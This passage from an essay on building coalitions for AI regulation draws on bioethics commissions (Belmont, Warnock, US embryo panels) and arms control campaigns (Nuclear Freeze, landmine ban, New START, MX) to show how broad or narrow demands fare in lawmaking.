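Most of their examples don't meet that standard. Two groups that both want a law on military AI, for example, could still disagree about whether to ban autonomous weapons or require a human operator. The incident-reporting clause discussed earlier is closer to what they had in mind, since it includes a deadline and a definition that people can accept or reject.

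Stix and Maas's historical evidence is also thin. They contrasted a bitter public quarrel over nanotechnology in 2003 with the 1975 Asilomar conference, where biologists agreed on precautions for experiments that combine DNA from different organisms. Both were mainly arguments among scientists, who didn't have to consult members or pass a bill. Stix and Maas also assumed that a united community has much more influence than a divided one, but the lobbying studies support this only in some settings.

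### What eleven commissioners agreed on

In 1974 the US Congress created the National Commission for the Protection of Human Subjects of Biomedical and Behavioral Research. Two years earlier, Americans had learned about the Tuskegee study, in which government doctors had left Black men with syphilis untreated for decades to observe the disease. The commission had to recommend rules for research on fetuses, children, prisoners and people in mental institutions.

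The commission's eleven members disagreed deeply about abortion. They included Kenneth Ryan, who ran obstetrics and gynaecology at Harvard, and David Louisell, a law professor strongly opposed to abortion (Gray 1995, *Bioethics Commissions*). Congress nevertheless made fetal research their first subject and gave them four months to report on it.

Stephen Toulmin, a philosopher on the staff, gave the best-known account of what happened. In a 2004 interview for HHS, the US health department, he recalled that members agreed much more about which research was acceptable than about why. After each round of discussion, perhaps two of the eleven disagreed with the rest. But "the Protestants agreed for Protestant reasons, the Catholics agreed for Catholic reasons", and so on. Toulmin and Albert Jonsen, a commissioner who was then a Catholic priest, later wrote a book defending casuistry, the practice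 of reasoning from particular cases.

Toulmin and Jonsen therefore had a theory that their memories supported. Toulmin's memory was also imperfect after thirty years. In the same interview, he confused Tuskegee with a different scandal, in which researchers injected people with cancerous material. His count of dissenters is best treated as a rough impression.

Other recollections support part of the claim. Gray, who also worked on the commission's staff, thought members cared more about finding recommendations they could all accept than about arguing for them rigorously. In 1993 Gray surveyed former members and staff, and six of each replied. Their complaints included ambiguous passages and recommendations on prisoners that went beyond the evidence. An agreement that leaves out the reasons would probably attract both complaints.

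But the members did share some reasons. In his own interview for HHS, Jonsen said the commission's most fundamental contribution was rejecting "crass social utilitarianism", the idea that benefits to society can justify using people as research material. A Catholic and a secular lawyer might reject that idea on different grounds, but they agreed on rejecting it as well as on which experiments to permit.

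Cases didn't always produce agreement either, but members who couldn't agree on a rule could still agree on who should decide. Jonsen remembered the commission nearly reaching a dead end over experiments on children that carried more than minimal risk and offered the child no direct benefit, but might help to stop an urgent threat such as polio. The commission had no general answer and concluded that people would have to judge such a case when it arose. The federal rules that followed send these proposals to the health secretary, who must consult experts and invite public comment.

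The agreement took a lot of work, according to Gray, though Toulmin can also make it sound as if the members simply discovered it. The commissioners met every month on a Friday and Saturday, beginning with a dinner or another social event on Friday night. The staff had a transcript within days of each meeting, combed it for points of agreement and turned it into a draft, which they posted ten days before the next meeting. Apart from two deaths, the membership never changed, so nobody had to start the argument again with newcomers.

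### How they wrote the Belmont principles

Congress also told the commission to identify the basic ethical principles behind research on people. About halfway through their term, the commissioners held a four-day retreat on this at Belmont House, a conference centre in Maryland. They revised drafts for two more years, shortening them each time. A small group then met at Jonsen's home in San Francisco with all the earlier versions, and Jonsen typed the final text while they edited.

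The Belmont Report ties each of its three principles to something a researcher has to do. Respect for persons requires informed consent, beneficence requires weighing risks against benefits, and justice requires choosing subjects fairly. Jonsen conceded that the applications of beneficence and justice were narrow. The commissioners confined justice to the choice of subjects because they had seen abuse there, in the use of prisoners, minorities and the sick poor, so they were partly generalising from cases they had already condemned.

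The commissioners didn't rank the principles or explain how to balance them. Toulmin thought the commissioners were "too easily satisfied" with the wording and hadn't looked hard enough at what happens when the principles conflict. Jonsen was less concerned, pointing out that American courts don't rank the rights in the Bill of Rights either and settle conflicts when a case comes up. In Sunstein's terms, the members had agreed on mid-level rules but left open both the philosophy behind them and how to decide many of the cases they covered.

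This would have been too vague as the commission's only product. But Jonsen intended the principles as a short preface to detailed regulations, which he considered the commission's main work. Most of the commission's recommendations eventually became federal rules. The exceptions include its proposals on people in mental institutions, which the department drafted as regulations but never adopted.

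### The Warnock Committee draws a line

Britain faced a similar problem after Louise Brown, the first baby conceived by in vitro fertilisation (IVF), was born there in 1978. No law covered human embryos in laboratories. In 1982 the government appointed a committee of sixteen under the Oxford philosopher Mary Warnock to propose one. *Developmental Landmarks and the Warnock Report* (Franklin 2019) reconstructs the committee's work from government files released in 2016.

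The committee faced two positions that argument was unlikely to reconcile. Some people believed that human life deserves full protection from fertilisation onwards. Many of them were religious, but Cavaliere (2017) notes in *A 14-day limit for bioethics* that others argued from the embryo's potential to become a person. Their opponents replied that a potential person is not an actual one, and that research could improve IVF and explain why some women keep miscarrying.

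Members decided early on to ask how much protection the law should give an embryo rather than when life begins, which they considered a matter of belief as much as science. Franklin found neither "ethical" nor "moral" in the list of questions that officials prepared for the debate on research. The officials asked which experiments should be allowed, up to what age of embryo, and who should enforce the limit.

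The committee spent its entire meeting on 9 November 1983 discussing research, starting with a count of the letters it had received. Eight supported IVF, 123 opposed IVF or surrogacy, and 284 objected to experiments on embryos. These figures must have made it hard to imagine Parliament allowing research without strict limits, even though people who write to a government inquiry are not a fair sample of the public.

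Officials had suggested several cut-off points, including the start of implantation in the womb at five or six days, its end at eleven or twelve, and day 14. They had also warned against choosing a limit just because scientists couldn't keep embryos alive any longer, since the next breakthrough would remove the justification. The committee needed to base the limit on a difference in the embryo itself.

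Anne McLaren, a developmental biologist on the committee, supplied one. At around two weeks, a line of cells called the primitive streak appears in the part of the embryo that will become the fetus. By then, most of the embryo's cells are forming the placenta and membranes. Until about then, the embryo can split into twins, so it is hard to call it one individual. McLaren's paper on where to set the limit is missing from the files, but Franklin thinks it shaped the diagrams and explanations that officials gave the other members.

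The minutes Franklin quotes show that the members settled on a 14-day limit in December and referred to the primitive streak in the wording. Franklin treats the November meeting as the decisive one, although the members didn't choose a number then.

The number mattered because people could count the days. In a 2008 interview, Warnock said the committee "desperately needed something" that would let a person mark off days on a calendar and know when an embryo had to be destroyed. A stage of development would have left room for dispute, because another scientist might propose a more important stage, or a laboratory might claim that its embryo was developing slowly. If breaking the rule was going to be a crime, it had to be clear whether someone had broken it.

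Members could accept this limit for different reasons. Jenny Croft, the committee's secretary, remembered that the point about twins persuaded most of them. Warnock had privately told officials that she had no objection to research at any stage, but she apparently accepted that the strength of public feeling required a cut-off. Croft thought the justification was "tortuous" and that no point in an embryo's development really makes it special.

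Not all sixteen committee members accepted the limit. Three opposed all research on embryos. Four more objected to creating embryos for research, though they would allow research on those left over from IVF. Only nine supported the full recommendation. The committee printed the dissents with its report in 1984, so the dissenters could support the rest of the report without seeming to have abandoned their objections.

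A limit alone wouldn't have reassured people who distrusted scientists, so the committee also proposed a licensing body. Parliament took six years to act. In 1985 a bill to ban embryo research won a large majority in an early vote in the House of Commons, and failed only because its opponents used up the available time. Franklin describes Warnock and McLaren lobbying almost constantly until 1990, when MPs voted by nearly two to one to allow research. The Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act of that year created the licensing body. According to Prospect's *Should the 14-day limit on embryo research be extended?*, it also made keeping an embryo past the limit a criminal offence. The limit is 14 days or the appearance of the primitive streak, whichever comes first.

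Critics on both sides called the 14-day limit arbitrary. Some wanted to allow research for as long as scientists could keep embryos alive, and others wanted to ban it. They were probably right that there is no great moral difference between day 13 and day 15. But Cavaliere argues that the committee's job was to keep public trust in a divided country, and that a compromise did this better than a more consistent theory would have.

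### Two American panels that failed

Ten years after Warnock reported, the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds most government medical research, asked a nineteen-member panel which embryo studies it should pay for. The panel recommended funding some research up to the appearance of the primitive streak, close to the British limit. It would also have let scientists create embryos for research in a few circumstances, although Patricia King, a law professor and one of the panel's co-chairs, dissented from part of that recommendation.

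President Clinton rejected the creation of embryos for research in December 1994, a few weeks after the Republicans won control of Congress. In January 1996 Congress went much further with the Dickey-Wicker amendment, a clause in a spending law that barred federal health money from any research that creates or destroys embryos. Congress then renewed it year after year.

The amendment did not stop privately funded work. The United States had no federal money for embryo research and no federal limit on how long a private laboratory could continue it. People who wanted to protect embryos had stopped the government from paying to destroy them, but they got less control over private laboratories than their British counterparts did.

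George W. Bush created the President's Council on Bioethics in 2001 and ordered it to explain the competing moral positions rather than make consensus its main concern. In 2002 its members agreed unanimously that the law should ban cloning to produce a child. On cloning embryos for research, ten members wanted a four-year moratorium and seven wanted to allow it under regulation.

The ten had an incompletely theorized agreement of their own, since some wanted a permanent ban and others wanted time for a national debate. It had little effect on Congress, where the House had already voted to ban all human cloning and the Senate was deadlocked. Even the unanimous recommendation didn't become law. Opponents of research cloning wouldn't vote for a ban that covered only cloning to produce babies, because they thought passing it would mean approving the creation of embryos that scientists then had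 to destroy. Supporters of the research refused to give it up in return for the ban on cloning babies that everyone wanted.

### Why two succeeded and two did not

| | National Commission | Warnock Committee | 1994 embryo panel | 2002 President's Council |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Recommend rules for research on people | Recommend a law on IVF and embryos | Say which embryo research to fund | Advise the president, with no duty to reach consensus |
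| Members | 11, from professions Congress listed | 16, including opponents of research | 19, with no outright opponent, according to critics | 18, from both sides |
| Chair | Elected by the members | Chosen by ministers | Chosen by NIH | Chosen by Bush, and a known opponent of cloning |
| Time | Four months for the first report | Two years | Less than a year | Six months for the cloning report |
| Route into law | Health secretary had to publish recommendations and explain any rejection | Government bill | NIH, unless the president or Congress objected | Congress, already deadlocked |

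Speed doesn't explain the results. The commission with the four-month deadline did well, and Gray thinks the early pressure helped its members learn to work together. How a chair gets the job probably matters less than what the chair tries to do, since ministers appointed Warnock, while the National Commission's members elected Ryan.

Membership may explain more. Warnock's committee included people who thought embryo research was wrong, so its members had to deal with that objection before Parliament did. Critics of the 1994 panel could say that nobody on it had represented them. The 2002 council also included both sides, but its report largely reproduced the national disagreement.

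What happened after a commission reported seems to have mattered most. In 1974 Congress required the health secretary to publish the National Commission's recommendations for comment and to give reasons for rejecting any of them, so officials couldn't quietly ignore them. A British government with a majority could make time for a bill. The American panels on embryo research had no such help, and opponents could use a spending law to block funding for the research.

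The main rival explanation is politics outside the commissions. Abortion divided the American parties much more sharply in 1994 than in 1975, and it never divided the British parties to the same degree. Four bodies in two countries are too few to show how much of the difference came from the way members worked. It is also debatable which ones succeeded because, as Gray points out, one side can see a report that breaks a deadlock as a success while the other sees it as a disaster.

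Creating embryos for research caused trouble in three of the four bodies, however. Seven of Warnock's sixteen members would not approve it. Clinton rejected it in 1994, and it split the 2002 council because cloning for research means creating an embryo in order to use it. A time limit works as a compromise between people who disagree about how much protection an embryo gains as it develops, but it offers very little to someone who objects to creating the embryo at all.

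### What happened when scientists reached day 14

For most of its history, the 14-day rule barely restricted researchers. According to Cavaliere, scientists could keep embryos alive in the laboratory for only about a week until 2016. Anna Smajdor, a professor of practical ethics quoted in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to report from an independent ethics body*, doubts that the limit was ever a moral constraint. She suggests it may have symbolized what the public would accept and shown that some things were off limits, even if nobody could do them.

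The rule's long survival is less impressive because the concession was easy to keep while it ruled out only research that nobody could yet do. When Parliament revised the law in 2008, it kept the rule and applied it to embryos that mix human and animal material. A harder test began in 2016, when teams in Britain and the United States kept embryos alive for 12 to 13 days. Some scientists and ethicists soon asked for a longer limit.

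Politicians and advisers were slower to respond. After a workshop on those experiments, the Nuffield Council on Bioethics, an independent British body, saw little chance of Parliament changing the law without a much clearer scientific case. Nuffield Foundation's *Nuffield Council on Bioethics publishes collection of views* quotes the council's former chair saying so. Warnock also defended the limit, and in 2017 she warned of a slippery slope if Parliament removed it, according to *HFEA propose removal of 14-day limit for experimenting on human embryos* by Right To Life UK, which campaigns against this research.

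In 2024, the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA), the regulator that Parliament created in 1990, changed its position and proposed extending the limit on human embryo research from 14 to 28 days (BioNews, *UK regulator recommends extending human embryo research limit to 28 days*). The HFEA acknowledged that some people oppose all embryo research, and that others accept the current limit but want scientists to learn more from the first 14 days before anyone extends it.

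On 8 December 2026 the Nuffield Council on Bioethics (2026) went slightly further than the regulator and recommended a maximum of 30 days. Researchers could then study how the tube that becomes the brain and spinal cord closes, and how organs begin to form. Each project that went past day 14 would need its own time limit within that maximum, which the regulator would approve and enforce as a condition of the licence.

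Right To Life UK immediately called the plan "macabre and deeply inhumane", according to pharmaphorum's *UK report calls for extension to embryo research time limit* (2026). The group also complained that the citizens' meeting behind the report had never voted on whether to scrap the existing limit. Smajdor objected that members of the public were moved by the prospect of medical benefits they had heard about from the scientists who would gain most directly from a longer limit.

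None of this has changed the law. In January 2026 a health minister said the government was still discussing the regulator's priorities for reform, according to Parallel Parliament's *Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority* (2026). As of December, the limit is still 14 days, and only Parliament can extend it.

For at least some researchers, support for the number was closer to Rawls's truce than to settled conviction, since they asked for more time once they could use it. The rest of the arrangement has held up better, and both the regulator and the Nuffield Council still want a fixed maximum in law, with a licence for every project. Some former supporters of the rule may feel that researchers are now taking back what they offered in 1990. Partners who agree on a number might avoid some of that resentment by also agreeing on who can change it and on what evidence. The same applies to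 AI laws that define dangerous models by computing power.

### Why a coalition has a harder job

A coalition's negotiators have less freedom than commissioners do. Jonsen assumed that the government had wanted a Catholic priest on the National Commission, but he didn't need his church's approval to vote for a recommendation. The president of a union or the director of an advocacy group usually answers to a board, members and donors, who weren't at the dinners and may see a carefully negotiated clause as a surrender.

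Disagreement also harms a commission less than it harms a coalition. Warnock's dissenters published their objections and stayed on the committee. If seven of sixteen organisations in a coalition published objections to its main demand, legislators would probably conclude that the demand had no chance of passing. The Laborers left the BlueGreen Alliance over their partners' position on Keystone XL.

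Governments can also choose commissioners who seem likely to listen to each other, while a coalition has to work with the leaders its member organisations already have. And a government has already asked for the commission's advice, whereas a coalition of near-term harm groups and catastrophic risk groups would have to win the government's attention, as Warnock and McLaren did during their six years of lobbying.

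The two AI camps could still borrow the commissions' way of drafting. A few people both sides trust could meet regularly, write clauses and record their disagreements without committing anyone to the text. The organisations would then decide whether to adopt it, and their members could still reject it.

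## Deciding how much to ask for: arms control campaigns

Drafters also have to decide how much a coalition should ask for. A demand that covers everything its members fear can attract almost anyone, but politicians may endorse it without changing what they do. It is harder for them to evade a demand about one device or one number, though many possible partners may then have no reason to join. Campaigners against nuclear weapons and landmines have made both kinds of demand over the past half-century, and their results only partly fit this pattern.

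### The Nuclear Freeze

By the late 1970s the American peace movement had many organisations but no common goal. Randall Forsberg, a defence researcher, wanted them to unite behind something they could win. Wittner's *The Nuclear Freeze and Its Impact* describes how Forsberg first suggested two goals, an end to the nuclear arms race and an end to military intervention abroad, then dropped the second. Several groups already wanted the United States to stop making nuclear weapons unilaterally. In December 1979 Forsberg told them that most Americans would agree if the groups asked the Soviet Union to stop too.

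Forsberg's "Call to Halt the Nuclear Arms Race", published in April 1980, asked the United States and the Soviet Union to stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. Forsberg explained in Time's *Thinking About The Unthinkable* that the goal "had to be simple, effective and bilateral in order to involve people".

People with different aims could support a nuclear freeze. Pacifists could treat it as a first step towards abolition, and arms control experts as a way to preserve the rough balance between the American and Soviet arsenals. The Catholic bishops opposed the arms race on moral grounds, in a letter that also condemned abortion and asked peace activists who disagreed to reconsider, as Maar notes in *A Force to be Reckoned With*. The American Nurses Association, Friends of the Earth and 25 national unions also backed the freeze. The AFL-CIO stayed out of the California campaign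 in 1982 because it wanted the Senate to ratify an earlier arms treaty first, but it backed the freeze by late 1983.

The campaign began with local ballots. In November 1980, voters in three state senate districts in western Massachusetts approved a freeze by 59% to 41%. It won in 30 of the 33 communities there that voted for Ronald Reagan the same day. In March 1982, 159 of 180 Vermont town meetings supported it, and in June somewhere between 750,000 and a million people rallied for it in New York. That autumn it was on the ballot in ten states and some cities and counties, which together held about a third of the American electorate. Arizona was the only state to reject it, though California approved it by just 52% to 48%. National polls put support at about 72%.

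These were impressive numbers for a movement less than three years old, but none of the votes were binding. A voter could support the freeze without deciding which missile the Air Force should give up or what should happen if the Soviet Union refused.

### What the House did to the text

Congress had to define a freeze in writing. In August 1982 the House considered a resolution calling for an immediate, negotiated freeze. Members voted 204 to 202 to replace it with a Republican text, according to Voteview's *97th Congress > House > Vote 590* (1982). The Congressional Research Service (1982) reported that the substitute supported a freeze only after both countries had sharply cut their forces to equal levels. Reagan had endorsed a similar idea. The substitute let members claim to support a freeze even though it might be many years away.

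The Democrats gained seats that autumn and tried again. Mackay, in *The nuclear freeze resolution*, counted 42 hours of debate on six days, much of it about whether the resolution would bind the president, which it would not. The House passed it on 4 May 1983 by 278 votes to 149. The text had moved far from Forsberg's, as the summary in Voteview's *98th Congress > House > Vote 83* (1983) shows.

| Question | Forsberg's Call, 1980 | House resolution, 1983 |
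|---|---|---|
| When should the freeze start? | Immediately | Negotiators should pursue an "immediate" freeze and also decide "when and how" to achieve one |
| Can new weapons go ahead? | No | Yes, until both countries have ratified an agreement |
| What comes afterwards? | The way is open for deep cuts | The freeze ends if cuts don't follow within a "reasonable, specified period" |

The House also wanted any freeze to let the United States replace old weapons one for one with others of the same type. Cortright, who ran the disarmament group SANE in those years, writes that the resolution grew from 16 lines to 152 in fifteen months. Leon Panetta, a Democrat, told both hawks and doves that "you can interpret anything you want in this resolution".

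Bob Michel, the Republican leader, said that "the pure 'freeze' has lost". In a statement (Reagan Library, 1983), Reagan welcomed the amendment on cuts and called the rest ambiguous and inconsistent. Later that month Congress approved money for the MX, a new missile with ten warheads. The Senate rejected the freeze resolution in November.

### Why the coalition shrank

Some White House staff saw early that they could borrow the movement's language. Maar quotes a 1982 memo in which James Cicconi, an aide, argued that the administration would not win over any significant part of the movement unless it adopted "freeze language". That year Reagan began telling audiences that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". In March 1983 he proposed the Strategic Defense Initiative, a shield against missiles, and some supporters openly hoped it would undercut the Freeze.

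All the major candidates for the 1984 Democratic presidential nomination endorsed a nuclear freeze, and so did the party platform. But Walter Mondale, the nominee, did not make arms control a defining issue, and he lost badly to Reagan, who was by then campaigning partly as a man of peace.

Meyer argues in *How to Save the World* that movements grow around demands short enough to fit on a placard, and decline when governments seem to be dealing with the problem. A broad coalition then becomes harder to hold together, even if the government has not done what the movement demanded. The Freeze also lost press coverage after 1983, and a deal with Moscow became less attractive when the Soviet Union shot down a Korean airliner that September. In California, local activists resented both the wealthy backer who ran the ballot campaign from Los Angeles and the decision to budget about $2 million for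 advertising. The national campaign merged with SANE in 1987.

### Did the Freeze change American policy?

The campaign failed to get any American government to adopt a freeze, but Wittner, Cortright and Maar credit it with changing Reagan's policy. Reagan had opposed every nuclear arms agreement his predecessors negotiated, and he moderated his language only after the movement had spread. White House memos cited by Maar show how worried the administration was. In April 1982, the national security adviser wrote that the freeze might be the administration's most important "national security opportunity and challenge".

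Some conservatives thought the movement had won. In *Reagan and Nuclear Disarmament*, Wittner quotes one of them, Terry Dolan, complaining that "the 'peace' movement has co-opted the administration". Much of the change also came before 1985, when Mikhail Gorbachev took power and made agreements much easier to reach.

Other historians think Reagan needed little persuading. Leffler (2018), in *Ronald Reagan and the Cold War*, emphasises the president's own wish to abolish nuclear weapons, a wish many of his advisers disdained. A lecture in the Heritage Foundation's *President Reagan's Legacy and U.S. Nuclear Weapons Policy* dates his interest in the subject to before he became governor of California. The Hoover Institution's *Reagan's Plan* treats his apparent change of heart as one stage of a single strategy to build up US forces first and negotiate later. The agreements that followed were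 not freezes either. The United States put new missiles into Europe in 1983, and a 1987 treaty eliminated that whole class of weapon on both sides.

A remark Reagan made in the autumn of 1983 supports both accounts. He told Secretary of State George Shultz that if "arms control remains an issue", he might propose eliminating all nuclear weapons. He was responding to public pressure, but the idea seems to have been his own, since the movement had asked for much less and Shultz was horrified.

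The memos are good evidence that the Freeze changed what the White House said, and they make it plausible that the campaign led to serious talks sooner, but they are poor evidence that it determined what the two sides agreed. Peterson (2011), in *Peace through strength*, also warns that former members wrote much of the movement's history, and Cortright is one of them.

### One weapon and no exceptions

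Campaigners against landmines asked governments to give up one weapon completely. Six organisations founded the International Campaign to Ban Landmines in 1992, and each mostly contributed the work it already did. Handicap International and Medico International helped people who had lost limbs, the Mines Advisory Group cleared minefields, and Physicians for Human Rights documented injuries. Human Rights Watch investigated who made and sold the mines and followed the legal drafting.

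The Vietnam Veterans of America Foundation gave the campaign money and credibility with soldiers. An American diplomat interviewed by ADST, an oral history project, names the foundation's head, Bobby Muller, and the campaign's coordinator, Jody Williams, as leaders of the campaign. In 1996 the foundation published an open letter to President Clinton in which retired generals, including the American commander in the 1991 Gulf War, supported a ban.

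The groups campaigning against landmines could work together without agreeing about war. A veteran who thought armies were necessary could work with a pacifist because neither had to take a position on tanks or nuclear weapons. Surgeons and mine clearers could describe what they had seen and leave the debate over Korea to people who followed the military arguments. By 1997 the campaign had more than a thousand member organisations.

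Its members also needed governments, since only governments can make a treaty. The existing talks worked by consensus, and in 1996 they produced weak rules full of exceptions. Canada then invited governments that wanted a ban to Ottawa, where its foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, challenged them to come back and sign a treaty by the end of 1997. Austria wrote the first draft with advice from campaigners, according to Peace Magazine, and the two sides worked closely through several rounds of meetings. Governments that disliked the idea could stay away but couldn't block it. Williams told one of those meetings that the campaign wanted a ban "without exceptions, reservations or loopholes", as quoted in the Arms Control Association's *Closing In On a Landmine Ban*.

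The United States decided to join the final negotiations in Oslo only two weeks before they began. Leklem reported that the United States wanted to keep mines in South Korea and to change the definition of an anti-personnel mine so it could keep some anti-tank systems that included them. At Oslo it dropped the Korean exception and asked for a nine-year delay instead, according to the Arms Control Association. It also wanted the right to leave the treaty if attacked.

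The Acronym Institute, a disarmament group that followed the talks, thought Australia, Germany and Spain would have accepted some of these demands. The majority would not. African delegations, about a third of the total and many from heavily mined countries, were especially firm. The conference could decide by a two-thirds vote, so the Americans withdrew rather than lose one. Axworthy said afterwards that the other governments "were not prepared to pay any price" for American participation.

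The campaign still failed to win over several major powers. Clinton refused to sign, citing the 37,000 American troops in South Korea, according to the Christian Science Monitor's *World's Small Powers Bypass US and UN to Ban Land Mines*. RFE/RL (1997) noted that Russia, India and China had not even attended. But 122 countries signed in Ottawa that December, making commitments that others could check. Each had to destroy its stockpile within four years and clear its minefields within ten. The treaty banned all anti-personnel mines, as it defined them, but left anti-vehicle mines legal. The Mines Advisory Group, now called MAG, credits the treaty with inspiring a similar ban on cluster munitions in 2008.

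### Europe's return to mines

The mine ban faced its hardest test after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland have all left the treaty, with Poland's withdrawal the last to take effect, on 20 February 2026 (Global Rift, *The Ottawa Treaty at 29*, 2026). Finland is moving to restart domestic production (Newdick, *Finland To Build A Million Landmines As Russian Threat Looms*, 2026) and plans to spend €100 million on a million mines. In *Finland's plan to acquire one million landmines*, Overton (2026) objects that the plan endangers civilians and weakens protections that took decades to build.

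*Från umbärlig till nödvändig*, a study by Sweden's defence research agency (FOI), attributes Finland's reversal on the landmine ban mainly to what Finnish planners learned about Russian tactics from the war in Ukraine. It also cites politics in Finland and the United States, and Finland's economy and population. Finland had joined the ban only in 2012, later than almost any other European country. Its support looks a lot like one of Rawls's temporary truces.

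Ukraine's position is more awkward. Under the treaty, a country at war can't complete its withdrawal until the fighting ends. Ukraine therefore says it has "suspended" the treaty, but Canada, the United Nations and legal experts say it has no right to do that.

The Oslo majority had good reason to refuse the American request for a way out in wartime. It would have let Ukraine use mines lawfully and stay in the treaty, but it would have let every other government that claimed to be under attack do the same, and armies lay most mines during wars. The five countries that left had to do so publicly and lose their standing as members, while about 160 others have stayed.

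The treaty's effect on casualties is harder to measure. In 1997, RFE/RL gave an estimate of 26,000 people killed or injured by mines each year. Global Rift cites a count of at least 6,929 in 2025, the most since 2020. That count also includes casualties from other explosives left behind by war. An estimate and a count of recorded cases aren't strictly comparable, but the gap is large enough that casualties have probably fallen.

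### New START and the price of ratification

New START, which the American and Russian presidents signed in April 2010, was much more modest than a freeze or a ban. Each country could deploy 1,550 long-range nuclear warheads on up to 700 missiles and bombers, and each could inspect the other's bases. The limits were exact but sometimes artificial, since each bomber counted as one warhead no matter how many it could carry.

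The treaty needed the votes of two-thirds of the senators present. Disarmament groups lobbied for it alongside people who had spent their careers running the arsenal. Seven former commanders of American nuclear forces supported it, as did five Republican former secretaries of state, including Henry Kissinger and Colin Powell. According to the signalling argument, the commanders' support should have carried particular weight, because nobody would expect them to back a treaty just because it cut weapons.

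Endorsements weren't enough, because in December 2009, 41 senators, more than enough to block a treaty, had told President Obama that they would not support cuts without a programme to modernise the remaining weapons. As a side payment, the administration promised to spend $80 billion, later raised to about $85 billion, over ten years on nuclear laboratories and factories, and more than $100 billion on maintaining and replacing missiles, submarines and bombers.

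On 22 December 2010 the Senate approved the treaty by 71 votes to 26. It needed 65 of the 97 votes cast, so the 58 Democrats and independents needed at least seven Republicans to join them, and thirteen did. Two of the thirteen represented Tennessee, where a plant at Oak Ridge makes uranium parts for warheads and was expected to get a new building under the plan. Jon Kyl of Arizona, who had bargained hardest for the money, voted no.

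Disarmament groups had joined to get limits and inspections, and in return they helped pass a treaty that came with a plan to rebuild much of the arsenal. The Los Alamos Study Group, which campaigns near one of the laboratories, had argued that this was a bad trade. In 2017 the Congressional Budget Office estimated that maintaining and modernising American nuclear forces would cost $1.2 trillion over thirty years. The groups got both limits and inspections at first, but inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed, and Russia suspended its participation in the treaty in 2023.

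Much of that money would probably have been spent anyway, because the submarines and missiles were old and presidents of both parties wanted to replace them. The promise was also not fully binding. In 2012 the administration put off a planned plutonium building, and Republicans accused it of breaking the bargain. But the weapons programme could outlast the treaty, which had an expiry date, because contractors and workers would defend the programme every year.

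New START expired on 5 February 2026. Lewis and Stein's *(Just Like) New START is Over* (2026) discusses reports of a handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months. Mamrov's *Гатилов* (2026), an article for a Russian state broadcaster, says Russia had offered to keep to the treaty's limits for a year if the United States did the same. Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026) reports that Washington wanted a better agreement that included China. When the six months were up, the newspaper's source said there was no dialogue.

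By late September the Kremlin was complaining that talks should have begun "yesterday" (DeCamp, 2026, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'*). In November the American, Russian and Chinese leaders met in Shenzhen. They reaffirmed that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought (Blinova, 2026, *Russian Nuclear Arsenal Remains Vital to National Security Amid EU Militarization*). All three could repeat this sentence, which Reagan had used in 1982, because it didn't commit them to a numerical limit.

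Disarmament groups have therefore lost the limits they wanted, while the programme to build new weapons continues. Supporting the treaty was still a reasonable choice, because if they had refused the deal in 2010, the weapons programme would probably have gone ahead without the years of limits and inspections. They could have pressed harder to make the spending depend on the limits staying in force, though it isn't clear that thirteen Republicans would have accepted that.

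### A narrow demand with many supporters

The Freeze and New START fit the expected trade-off fairly well. The Freeze recruited millions of people quickly, but the House then added many exceptions to its demand. New START never had a mass movement behind it, but it allowed inspectors to count missiles. The campaign against the MX missile fits much less well, because it combined a narrow target with an unusually wide coalition.

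The original plan was to move 200 MX missiles around 25,000 square miles of Utah and Nevada, an area five times the size of Connecticut. Ranchers and Native American communities wanted to keep the land. Environmentalists worried about the desert, taxpayers' organisations about the cost, and peace groups about nuclear war. The Mormon church, which did not usually side with the peace movement, publicly opposed the plan in 1981. The government abandoned the scheme but still wanted the missile.

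Cortright writes that the work then shifted from local partners to arms control supporters in Congress. In December 1982, Congress held up money for production. Cockburn and Ridgeway (1983), in *The Freeze Movement Versus Reagan*, write that no modern president had previously lost a vote on an important weapons programme. After years of further votes, a 1985 compromise limited the missiles to 50.

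The MX attracted so many opponents because it threatened different people in different ways. A narrow demand can therefore win broad support if enough people have their own reasons to want it, as the landmine campaign also found. But some of those reasons may disappear early. Ranchers, for example, had less at stake once the missiles were no longer coming to Utah.

Breadth and vagueness are also separate problems. Forsberg's demand was broad but fairly clear about what should stop and when. It became vague when members of Congress had to turn it into a resolution, and Cortright admits that the Freeze campaign was not prepared for that kind of politics. The MX campaign made concessions too, but its supporters could easily compare 50 missiles with 200. Freeze supporters had a much harder time telling how much had been given up when "immediately" became "when and how".

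A precise demand can still lead to a bad deal. Moderates including Al Gore, then a congressman, and William Cohen, a Republican senator, offered to support some MX missiles if the White House negotiated more seriously with Moscow. Disarmament groups rejected the idea, but their pressure had given the moderates bargaining power.

Broad and narrow demands can also help each other. SANE and its partners also supported the Freeze, and the volunteers the Freeze had brought into politics could write to Congress about the MX. After 1983 many Freeze organisers moved to a narrower goal, an end to nuclear testing, which they called the "quick freeze". Congress suspended American tests in 1992. A coalition could recruit with a broad demand and lobby for a narrow one, if it agrees on the narrow text before legislators start writing their own.

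### Demands about AI

Calls to prohibit superintelligence share the Freeze's main strength, since people can support them for many reasons and the demand fits on a placard. Lawmakers could also weaken them, as they did the Freeze. Superintelligence is harder to define than a mine, so a ban would probably rely on a stand-in such as computing power or performance on certain tests. Lawmakers could keep the word "ban" but limit its effect through that definition, or through exceptions for research and defence.

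A duty to report dangerous incidents within 15 days is much less ambitious, but an agency can tell whether a report is late. Whether a campaign for this duty could recruit as widely as the MX campaign did would depend on how many organisations think the definition of an incident covers injuries to their own members.

International promises about AI would have to survive the kind of pressure that led Finland to leave the mine treaty. Zaghloul (2026), in *Finland's Landmine U-Turn Raises Questions About Its Global AI Control Push*, discusses the country's mine purchase alongside its campaign for global control of AI. The two policies don't contradict each other, but Finland gave up mines when Russia seemed less dangerous and wanted them back when Russia seemed more dangerous. A government that had promised not to build some AI system might likewise abandon that promise if it thought a rival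 was building one.

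## Setting the rules of the alliance

Members of a coalition often agree on a demand without agreeing on who may change it. If a legislator then offers a trade and one member wants to take it, nobody knows whether that member may accept. Members can avoid much of this confusion by settling eight things beforehand: the coalition's scope, its form, how it decides, who speaks for it, what members may do on their own, how they share money and credit, how they handle amendments under a deadline, and how the arrangement ends.

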